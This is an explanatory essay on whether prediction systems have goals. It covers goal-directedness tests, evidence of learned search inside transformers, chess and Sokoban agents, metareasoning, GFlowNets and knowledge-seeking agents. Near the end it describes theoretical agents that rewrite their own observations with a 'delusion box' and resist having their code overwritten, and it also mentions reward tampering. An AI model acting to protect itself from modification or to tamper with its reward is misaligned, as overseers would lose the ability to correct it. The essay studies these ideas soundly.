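A better test is to ask why the extra weight is there. For example, a householder might double the weight of snow in a simpler classifier that only says "snow" or "no snow", because a missed snowfall is twice as bad as a false alarm. The classifier would then say "snow" whenever the true probability is above one third, instead of one half. A person with accurate probabilities and the householder's priorities would use the same threshold, so the classifier's answers alone can't distinguish a mistaken belief about snow from a preference about the costs of error. But if the householder built a roof over the path, so that snow no longer mattered,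 they would have no reason for the extra weight and would remove it, whereas a bias left over from a quirk of training would stay.

Consequence invariance captures this difference. Fornasiere and colleagues state it as a requirement that the estimator and every update to it be the same whatever utility function we choose over the effects of its predictions. The accidental bias meets this requirement because it would be there whatever anyone wanted, but the householder's weighting doesn't. If we count an asymmetry as a preference only when it depends on the value of outcomes, the accidental bias is just an error under all three tests. The double-weighted classifier does express a preference, but the preference is the householder's. The drawback is that two classifiers with identical weights can get different results because of how they came to have them. Consequence invariance is also a property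 of training, so we can't use it to tell what a finished network does with its score.

### Changing what actions do

The roof over the path is an example of a more general experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

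Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30%. If an experimenter reverses the odds of where the cheese is and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, the mouse starts going left.

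Kenton and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. It varies how each part of a system depends on its causes and records which decision rules change. It can also separate ends from means. If the experimenter disconnects the mouse's position from the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the experimenter disconnects the mouse's choice from its position, the mouse also stops adapting to the odds for the cheese, which confirms that it was adapting because of the effects its choice would have.

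The result depends on whether we count the process that created the system as part of it. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat the process that trains a reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stops adapting when training ends.

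To run the test on the ranker, we could connect it to a valve so that reporting "sprinkler" shuts off the water. With fixed weights, it keeps reporting "sprinkler", so it isn't an agent. A chess program with built-in rules doesn't adapt either if the knights start to move differently. A program adapts if it takes the rules as an input or if someone retrains it under the new rules.

A ranker considered together with its training is comparable to the critic in some reinforcement learners. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and a second part, the actor, uses those predictions to choose an action. Although the critic only predicts, the algorithm identifies it as a decision-maker with the utility −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. By the same reasoning, the ranker and its training together are a decision-maker whose goal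 is a good training score, because changing how training scores the reports would change the reports. The weather is still not a goal, because this morning's report can't alter last night's weather, which leaves no influence for training to adapt to.

The same example shows why testing the predictor alone is not enough. Kenton and colleagues point out that an analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence its surroundings, because the actor and critic together are trying to do so. In another example, researchers had judged a content recommender safe because it aimed at the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than at actual clicks. But if the model came from past click data, a change in how recommendations affect people would change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. They conclude that the recommender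 would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. Their approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. They pick a candidate utility function U and ask how much better one can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues U than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n possible actions, the measure is

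MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) ÷ Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]), and the sum runs over all n actions d′

Here π is the system's actual policy, s is what it observes and d is what it does. The hypothetical agent π_β pursues U with reliability β. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more consistently. The measure uses the value of β for which π_β best predicts what the real system does.

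In their example, a mouse that can see the cheese goes toward it 80% of the time, and U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction gives the mouse's actions an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

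The ranker has three possible reports, so its maximum score is log 3, or 1.10. If U is 1 for naming the true cause and 0 otherwise, a ranker that always reports rain on wet mornings reaches this maximum, because rain is the best single guess. The likelihood-only ranker, which chooses at random between rain and snow, is right about 32% of the time, slightly less often than if it guessed among all three reports, and scores 0.001. Both rank causes systematically, but only the first has a criterion that matches the goal we proposed, so a low score may just mean that we tested the wrong goal.

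MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness when the proposed goal concerns something it can't affect. Every ranker therefore scores zero for a goal about last night's weather. But Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that when a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, zero is also the highest score any behavior could get. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese, or that the ranker has no preference about the weather. Testing for such a preference requires an experiment in which the system has some influence over the outcome.

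The measure also depends heavily on which variables the experimenter includes. If the set of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic system has maximal goal-directedness toward its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. They also warn that the measure covers only situations where someone observes the system. A network that ranks honestly on the test data and behaves differently elsewhere could get the same score as one that always ranks honestly.

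### What each test has to observe

The table gives the results for a ranker with fixed weights that explains last night's weather, and for the chess program.

| Test | Wet-grass ranker | Chess program | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of fit | Revises its explanation | Changes the board | Needed if the system can't act |
| Reasons for each step | No step occurs because of outside effects | Outside effects matter against a person, not in a game in memory | Needed |
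| Broken symmetry | No preference if the score is correct; disputed if it is biased | Prefers winning | Needed, with the training history, to explain a bias |
| Adapting to changed effects | Doesn't adapt | Adapts if the rules are an input | Not needed, but someone must change the effects |
| Goal-directedness measure | Zero for the weather, up to 1.10 for accuracy | Above zero for winning, if it plays better than at random | Not needed, but someone must try other policies in the environment |

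Behavioral tests can also confuse a lack of motivation with a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by comparing a system's performance with the best it could do if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R_c − R₀)

Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a system applies its abilities to a goal that someone has given it. Their score is (R − R₀)/(R_c − R₀), where R is the system's average performance, R₀ is that of random actions, and R_c is an estimate of what its abilities allow, based on separate tests of each subtask. A ranker that could name the right cause on 60% of wet mornings but managed only 47%, when guessing gives 33%, would score about 0.5. They had language models build towers from blocks of unknown height, using a gauge that gave noisy readings. Most of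 the models could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. A high score doesn't rule out other goals, because it only measures how fully a system pursues the one it was given.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any goal-directedness score measures an objective property. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behavior in one maze fits all three. They conclude that such scores only indicate how well a formal model fits the system. The ranker raises the same problem, since its answers may be equally consistent with ranking by accuracy, by goodness of fit or by low training loss. This ambiguity matters less for safety, because all three are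 standards for answers, and the safety question is whether the ranker also favors some state of the garden. An experiment that gives it influence over the garden could provide evidence about that, even if nobody can say precisely which standard it uses.

Examining a network's internals can reveal its representations without necessarily revealing what they are for. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined internal and behavioral evidence. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk through simple mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But in mazes that contained a key and no door, it picked up the useless key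 in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. We can't tell from behavior alone whether the model was attracted to keys or wrongly predicted that it would need one.

Arghal and colleagues then used probes, small networks trained to read specific information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. A probe on the garden network might similarly recover "snow, 0.08". That number could be an estimate of whether it snowed or a measure of how desirable snow is, just as the gardener's ratings could match the ranker's scores. To find out which, researchers would have to change the number inside the network and see whether the network then reports more snow or starts choosing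 outputs that would bring snow about.

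## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have examined the internals of several trained networks that run something like a search. Some fit explanations to data, as the wet-grass ranker does, while others plan sequences of moves in games. Researchers have used the word "mesa-optimization" for both kinds, so it matters what each network ranks and whether it contains a score.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

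A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer can do this for a very simple kind of explanation, a straight line through some data.

Suppose a householder puts a rain gauge under the sprinkler. One hour of sprinkling adds 2 mm of water and two hours add 4 mm, and a network has to predict the reading after three hours. A hypothesis here is a number w, the millimeters that fall per hour. Its score is half its average squared error on the examples, and lower is better:

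L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the number of hours in example i, yᵢ is the reading and N is the number of examples. Gradient descent improves a guess by moving it against the slope of L, with a step size η:

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.2, the first step is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the model predicts 3 mm for three hours. Each further step halves the error, so the prediction rises to 4.5 mm, then 5.25 mm, and approaches 6 mm.

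An attention layer can produce the first of these predictions without writing w down anywhere. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. It computes a key and a value for each example and a query for the new case, multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, and adds up the results. (This is linear attention. Ordinary transformers also pass the products of keys and queries through a normalizing function called softmax.) Let the key be xᵢ, the value yᵢ and the query the new input x, and let the layer multiply the sum by η/N. Its output is then

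(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x) = 0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

This equals Δw times x, the prediction after one gradient step. The full construction also works for lists of numbers and for nonzero starting guesses. With a nonzero starting guess, the value is that guess's error on that example. Stacking several layers gives several gradient steps.

The construction only proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with its own random rule and usually ten examples. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were so close to the constructed ones that a layer using the average of the two sets performed just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the trained and constructed layers got worse in the same way. Deeper networks did better than plain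 gradient descent, but a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, with two adjustable numbers per layer, matched them well. The transformers were small, the problems had no noise, and the match was looser for layers with softmax.

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next value in artificial sequences, a task closer to the way language models learn. They called the squared error over the values seen so far the "mesa-objective". Single linear layers again carried out one gradient step almost exactly. In standard transformers with seven layers, the error fell with input length very nearly as it did for seven steps of an algorithm the researchers had constructed. This is weaker evidence than the single-layer result, where the weights themselves match, because different algorithms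 can have the same error curve.

It is less clear that these networks contain a score. The single layer needs only the errors and never computes L. It produces one candidate without comparing it with any other. The linear-attention transformer described in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) is even less like a search, because it is built to approximate the exact formula for the best-fitting line, which gives the answer without trying alternatives. Skill at regression is therefore not evidence of a search. In the deeper networks, each layer improves on the previous layer's guess, but the only sign of a criterion is the direction in which the guesses move.

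If we attribute a criterion to these networks, it is a score for explanations. Squared error ranks lines in the same order as likelihood when measurement errors follow a bell curve. One of the algorithms in the 2023 paper also penalizes large weights, which has the same effect as a prior that favors small weights.

The criterion can also be wrong for a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each value depended on the one before, so the networks learned to pair neighbors. When the researchers then gave them lists of separate examples, each an input followed by its label, the networks also paired each label with the unrelated input that came after it. Their predictions were less accurate than the examples allowed, and at first the error grew as more examples were added. In Hubinger's terms this criterion is pseudo-aligned, but its only effect was to make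 the regression less accurate.

### MesaNet

Researchers had to infer the inner loss of those networks from weights and behavior. In a newer language model, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, made such a loss part of the design. The model has the general layout of a transformer, but with a "Mesa layer" in place of ordinary attention. At each word, this layer looks for the matrix Φ that minimizes

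½ Σ ζᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ)

The first term is Φ's squared error in predicting each value vᵢ from its key kᵢ over the words so far, with weights ζᵢ that can make older words count for less. The second term penalizes large entries in Φ, as a prior would. The layer applies the best Φ to the current query and passes on the result. Several competing designs take one small step toward such a solution at each word. The Mesa layer instead runs a standard solver, the conjugate gradient method, until it is close to the true minimum.

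Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with between 140 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest predicted text about as well on average as a standard transformer of the same size, but was better near the start of a passage and worse further on. It scored lower than the transformer on tasks that involve finding information given earlier in the input (41.8% against 52.3%) and higher on unscrambling words after 100 examples (10.1% against 7.0%). Reducing the number of solver steps made its predictions worse, especially late in a passage. When the solver could stop as soon as its answer was accurate enough, it took about 9 steps on average instead of 30, and the model did just as well.

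MesaNet contains an explicit criterion and optimizes it at run time while processing real language. Programmers wrote the solver and chose squared error, but training determined the keys, values and penalties, and so which problem each layer solves. Von Oswald and colleagues relate their work to mesa-optimization with the qualification that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers.

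The word has come to cover searches whose only candidates are regression weights. This fits the 2019 definition reasonably well, since an objective guides an internal search, but the word no longer implies the danger that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. A Mesa layer ranks matrices by how well they fit text already in the input, and its formula has no term for anything that happens after the network answers. Running the solver for longer makes the fit more exact but doesn't add such a term. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) similarly write that regression in the earlier transformers "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". The formula settles the question only for the layer, though. Other parts of the network supply the keys and use the result, and they could be doing something else.

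### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external tree search. The network plays well even without the search, reaching a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess with a single pass per position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network looks ahead during that pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In each, the player makes a winning move, the opponent replies and the player follows up.

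Their main technique was activation patching. They altered each position slightly so that Leela chose a different move, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the internal activity for one square from the altered version into the original. If the network's preference for the winning move dropped, the activity on that square had mattered. The square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important, even though that move was still two turns away. Patching it in one of the later layers had an effect equivalent to lowering the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%.

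Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that carries information from the follow-up square back to the square of the first move. They set it to zero, which changed one of about 1.5 million such numbers, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles this did almost as much damage as the average patch. A probe correctly identified the follow-up move from the network's activity 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained copy. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does, and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead.

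A network can contain a search and still not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the late layers replaced the winning move, usually with a quieter one. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from concepts such as king safety, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

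Leela's network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, this estimate was better for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network chose. So the network can compute a score that ranks the two moves correctly, but that score doesn't determine its choice.

Leela is also an awkward example of world-directed search, because it learns to choose moves by predicting the share of visits that an external tree search gave to each one. The tree search favors moves that lead to wins, so the network gets better at predicting those shares by working out good lines of play. Choosing its top move each turn produces strong play. Training on prediction alone can therefore produce machinery for comparing actions, at least when the prediction target is the result of such a comparison.

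### Plans in Sokoban agents

The case is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of its rules. The researchers used probes to read from the agent's activity whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. Together these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the routes became more accurate.

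The probes alone couldn't show whether the routes were a plan or only a forecast of what the agent would do for other reasons. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added patterns to the agent's activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent toward the long one. If the routes had been only a forecast, this would have made the forecast wrong without changing the agent's behavior. But the agent usually took the long route, which suggests that the representation guided its behavior, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example.

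Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a similar agent builds its plans. The agent stores them in parts of its memory that the researchers call path channels, and its weights extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a path and erases it. When two paths compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The agent had trained only on small boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the connections that extend paths.

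| Network | What the researchers changed | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Jenner and colleagues) | Activity on the follow-up square | Log odds of the winning move fell by 1.88 | 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares |
| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | The agent's planned route | Agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts | 27.8% with random patterns |
| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | The planned route of a box | Agent pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of attempts | 4.1% with random patterns |
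| Sokoban (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Stored contents of the 59 path channels | Solve rate fell by 57.6% | 10.5% for the 37 other channels |

The last comparison is a little unfair because there are more path channels than other channels. With only 37 path channels, chosen at random, the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

The activity in the path channels works somewhat like a score, since it determines which path the agent takes. But part of the agent's criterion isn't in any readable number. The training reward included a small penalty for every step, but the activity doesn't get weaker as a path gets longer. The agent tends to take short routes only because they are the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and that this one's learned values differ harmlessly from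 its training reward.

### Reasons to doubt that training produces search

Besides the calculation in bits, Hubinger and colleagues gave another reason to expect learned searches: training favors compact programs, and a program that searches for good moves can be much shorter than a list of them. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from 2022, objects that this argument works only if computation is unlimited. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which is too slow to be practical. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and evaluating candidates that it then discards uses computation that could have gone into a better first guess. The post therefore predicts that most networks will rely on bundles of heuristics, except on problems with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes.

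The regression and Sokoban results mostly fit the exception. Each regression problem had a new rule and each Sokoban level a new layout, so stored answers would have helped little. Chess has many more regularities. In the comments, the post's author tentatively guessed that the move-choosing network of AlphaZero, the system Leela is based on, doesn't search, although it learns to imitate a search. The look-ahead in Leela counts against that guess. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard to solve with heuristics, and in the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, learned preferences for safe play overrode the look-ahead.

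Programmers built a solver into MesaNet, so the network can't be used to test whether training would produce one. It does support the premise that search takes a lot of computation, since von Oswald and colleagues consider the extra computation MesaNet's biggest shortcoming. The trained network also made limited use of the solver. In each layer, only one or two of the parallel units had problems that required more solver steps as the text got longer.

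Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. The post's author considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, and thinks five steps of gradient descent followed by an action would hardly qualify. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that a search takes any problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, and that efficient methods evaluate few candidates directly. The regression transformers are doubtful cases on either view, because they take about one step per layer and solve only one kind of problem.

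*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that transformers in particular would learn to search. Information passes through a transformer's layers once, so the number of layers limits the number of consecutive steps. The layers also don't share weights, so a network that needs the same operation at several stages has to learn it several times. Both limits are visible in the transformers that researchers have examined, but neither prevented something like a search. The regression transformers took about as many steps as they had layers, often with a different step size in each. Leela's network has 22 attention units that follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread across its 15 layers, and it uses at least some of them to work out the consequences of later moves. The Sokoban agents aren't transformers and reuse the same weights at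 every step.

NicholasKees and janus also warned that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with what the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this had happened in earlier work on Sokoban. Their attempts to change the agent's movements succeeded 20.7% of the time when they used the patterns found by a probe, and 53.2% of the time when they changed the relevant channels directly. The warning also applies to the deeper regression transformers, where much of the evidence comes from probes and error curves.

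*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post by Beren Millidge, distinguishes direct optimizers, which search for the best answer to each case as it comes up, from amortized ones, which have learned a mapping from cases to answers. If a network optimizes directly, more computation at run time should improve its answers. More computation does help MesaNet's solver, and it helped a Sokoban agent, which solved 4.7% more levels when it could process the first position ten times. A trained regression layer gave worse answers when researchers applied it repeatedly, because training had tuned it for a single step, but when they reduced each update by a quarter, its error kept falling for 50 steps.

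Most of these systems combine the two methods. Leela's network makes a quick learned guess, partly by looking ahead, and the external search improves on it. The Sokoban agent learned a mapping from positions to moves that includes a way of planning. As with Skalse's two senses of "optimizer", neither category implies a preference about the world. MesaNet optimizes directly but ranks only matrices, while a purely heuristic chess network would still push the game toward a win.

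## When the score also chooses computations, observations or actions

The wet-grass ranker uses its score only to rank explanations. A larger system might use the same score, or one derived from it, to decide what to compute next, where to point a camera or what to do in the garden. Using the score for some of these choices makes it a preference about the world, even if nobody changes the formula.

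### Choosing what to compute

A ranker that faces too many hypotheses to score them all needs a rule for what to examine next and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed such a rule in 1991, as part of a theory called rational metareasoning. They gave each computation a value, which is the improvement it is expected to bring to the final decision, minus its cost. The cost is usually time or energy, as *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains. If the system will answer straight after the computation, the value is

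VOC(c, b) = E[ max over a of U(a | b′) ] − max over a of U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b is what the system believes now, c is the computation, b′ is what it will believe afterwards, and U(a | b) is how good the answer or action a is expected to be, given b. When no computation has a positive value, the system stops and gives its best answer.

Suppose the householder supplies two long logs along with the word "wet", one from the water meter and one from a thermometer. Processing either log carries a penalty of 0.10, and U is the probability of naming the right cause. The best answer so far is rain, with a 60% chance of being right. The meter log shows whether the sprinkler ran. There is a 36% chance that it did, in which case the network can name the sprinkler with certainty. Otherwise, "rain" will be right 94% of the time. Processing the meter log therefore raises expected accuracy to 0.96, so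 its value is 0.96 − 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.26. The thermometer log can only confirm snow or rule it out. It raises expected accuracy to 0.64, so its value is −0.06. The network therefore processes the meter log. If the sprinkler didn't run, the thermometer log could add only another 0.06, which is less than the penalty, so the network stops and reports rain.

Russell and Wefald's full definition also counts the benefit of later computations, which generally makes the value intractable. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) lists the one-step version used here as an approximation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) warns that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because choosing the best computation can take more effort than it saves. A trained network would probably learn a rough rule instead.

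Such a rule has no aim of its own, because its U comes from the decision that the computations serve. In an example from *Learning to select computations* (2017), the decision is which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and U combines the cost of evacuating with the expected harm to people left in a city that the tornado hits. If U is accuracy, a computation is worth doing only for the accuracy it adds. Checking the thermometer log is worth more when U reflects the householder's risk of slipping on ice, although snow is no more probable. A network may therefore keep examining snow because of somebody's priorities, rather than because it overestimates the probability of snow.

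The choice of computation can still affect the garden. The machine salts the path when the chance of ice passes 10%. If the network never reads the thermometer log, it puts the chance of ice at 4% every wet morning and the machine stays off. If it always reads the log, then on 4% of those mornings it finds snow, raises the chance of ice to 50% and sets off the machine. The average probability of snow is the same either way, but the path gets salted more often. A network whose U included salt could use this to change how much salt is spread without stating a false probability. If U is accuracy, the extra salt is only a side effect.

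### Building a hypothesis for a reward

Some systems assemble a hypothesis piece by piece, so that each computation also helps decide which hypothesis they end up with. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, set out the theory of one such method, the generative flow network or GFlowNet. It learns to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a number called the reward. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) applied it to diagrams of causes and effects. The network starts with an empty diagram, and each action either adds an arrow or stops. For a finished diagram G and data D, the reward is

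R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G)

This is prior times likelihood, so a network that samples in proportion to the reward is sampling from the posterior.

The "flow" is like water. In the garden example, 0.270 units must come out at rain, 0.160 at the sprinkler and 0.018 at snow. Suppose the network first chooses between "sky" and "hose", and after "sky" it chooses between rain and snow. Then 0.288 of the total 0.448 must pass through "sky", so the network should choose "sky" with probability 0.64 and then rain with probability 0.94. The product is 0.60, the posterior for rain. Training adjusts the flows until they balance at every step, which doesn't require a list of all the hypotheses.

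Words such as "reward" and "action" come from reinforcement learning, and the mathematics is similar. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024) points to a close relationship between GFlowNet training and a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied choices. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the method, says that the reward "gives a notion of preference for some objects over others". Here the objects are diagrams, and "preference" means that the network produces some of them more often. The reward for "snow" depends on a prior and a fixed dataset, and the network's actions while building a diagram can't change either. Even a network that maximized this reward would only answer "rain" every time, and would have no reason to make it rain.

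A GFlowNet doesn't maximize its reward, since it names snow on 4% of wet mornings. In the paper that proposed Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues mention that changing the "temperature" can turn it into an approximate optimizer. For instance, cubing every reward raises the share of rain from 60% to 83%. This makes the network favor high-reward explanations more strongly, but it doesn't add another objective. The reward can also be wrong. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) notes that researchers often give all diagrams the same prior when they have no other information. The reward then ranks diagrams by likelihood alone, which is the mistake that made snow look as probable as rain.

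Bengio and colleagues want to use GFlowNets to approximate the posterior over theories. They describe the "environment" of this training as purely computational, because it consists of a static dataset and a predefined prior. They ask whether the system might still learn to tamper with its reward, as an agent trained in a simulation might. They answer that the system would keep many hypotheses instead of one reward-maximizing policy, carry no memory from one query to the next, and answer all kinds of questions, not just questions about what to do. These are reasons to expect that the system would have no goals, but they don't prove it.

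They also suggest a second use, in which a GFlowNet looks for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty about a particular question. A false but persuasive explanation may reduce uncertainty as much as a true one, so the score no longer measures how probable the explanation is. But it is still a score for text inside the computer.

### Choosing where to look

The score can also determine which data come in. In *Learning to Look by Self-Prediction*, Grimes, Modayil and colleagues (2023) trained two networks together. One predicted a robot's future sensor readings from a camera image. The other moved the camera, and its reward was the negative of the first network's error. Without being told which views were good, the second network learned to keep the relevant sensor at one place in the picture. The researchers called this place a "behavioral fovea", after the part of the eye with the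 sharpest vision. In a 2022 workshop version, they also reported that the network avoided views in which something blocked the sensor. When they switched to a camera with a sharper central region, the network aimed it more precisely.

In this experiment, the predictor could reduce prediction error by making better guesses, whereas the camera controller could reduce it only by changing what was in front of the lens. The predictor therefore had the detective's direction of fit, and the controller had the shopper's. The controller had a preference about something physical, where the camera pointed, even though its reward depended only on prediction accuracy.

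The preference was narrow, partly because the researchers specified which sensor to predict. If the controller could have chosen the sensor, it might have picked one that never changes. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) describes a setup without a fixed target. A simulated camera 32 pixels wide moved over a picture 512 pixels wide, and a network predicted the camera's next view. One controller moved the camera to minimize prediction error, for which a blank patch of the picture would be ideal. Another moved it to maximize the error, and a third to maximize the rate of learning. The vision system in *Saccadic Predictive Vision Model with a Fovea* (2018) also moves toward regions of high error, to reduce the errors there.

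Engineers have built some cameras to point where prediction error is low and others to point where it is high, in both cases to get good predictions. Bengio and colleagues call an arbitrary choice between an aim and its negation a goal. A rule for pointing a camera leaves room for such a choice, although a correct posterior does not.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Information can even be an agent's entire utility. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, defined an idealized agent whose only goal is to explore its world fully. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), it appears alongside an agent that seeks correct predictions. Both plan with unlimited computing power and consider every environment that a program could produce. They differ mainly in their utility after a history h of actions and observations:

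- Prediction-seeking: u(h) = 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, and 0 otherwise.
- Knowledge-seeking: u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments that are consistent with h.

An observation that rules out many environments lowers ρ(h), so the second agent gains most from observations it didn't expect.

Ring and Orseau then gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite observations before the agent receives them. They argue informally that the prediction-seeking agent will program the box to produce a predictable sequence, and so stop observing the world. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because output it programmed itself rules out no further hypotheses. Orseau explained in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that such an agent can't plant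 new knowledge in its environment, since it would already know whatever it planted.

Next, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code. The prediction-seeking agent now has a reason to protect itself, because if a simpler program replaced it and left the box switched off, unpredictable observations would return and its score would fall. They conclude that it would behave much like an agent whose only goal is survival. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to prevent changes to its code, because it has to keep choosing informative actions, but survival alone is not enough for a high score. Neither formula includes the agent's code or survival, so the self-protection comes from planning actions to raise a score based entirely on prediction or knowledge.

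In the interview, Orseau described a flaw in the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent. The agent was designed for worlds without randomness, so it might mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes agents that seek entropy, meaning unpredictable observations, from agents that seek information about which environment they are in. In the garden, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and reading the water meter has 0.94 bits because the chance that the sprinkler ran is somewhat below half. An entropy-seeking agent would therefore choose to watch the coin, even though an information-seeking agent would learn nothing from it and would gain 0.94 bits about the wet grass from the meter. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013)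 proves that its information-seeking agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids traps that it could never leave.

If an agent like this tended a garden, it would run the sprinkler on some nights and not on others to find out what happens, and it might dig up the pipes. It would prefer a garden in which it had done the experiment to one in which it hadn't, even though it would have no preference between wet and dry grass.

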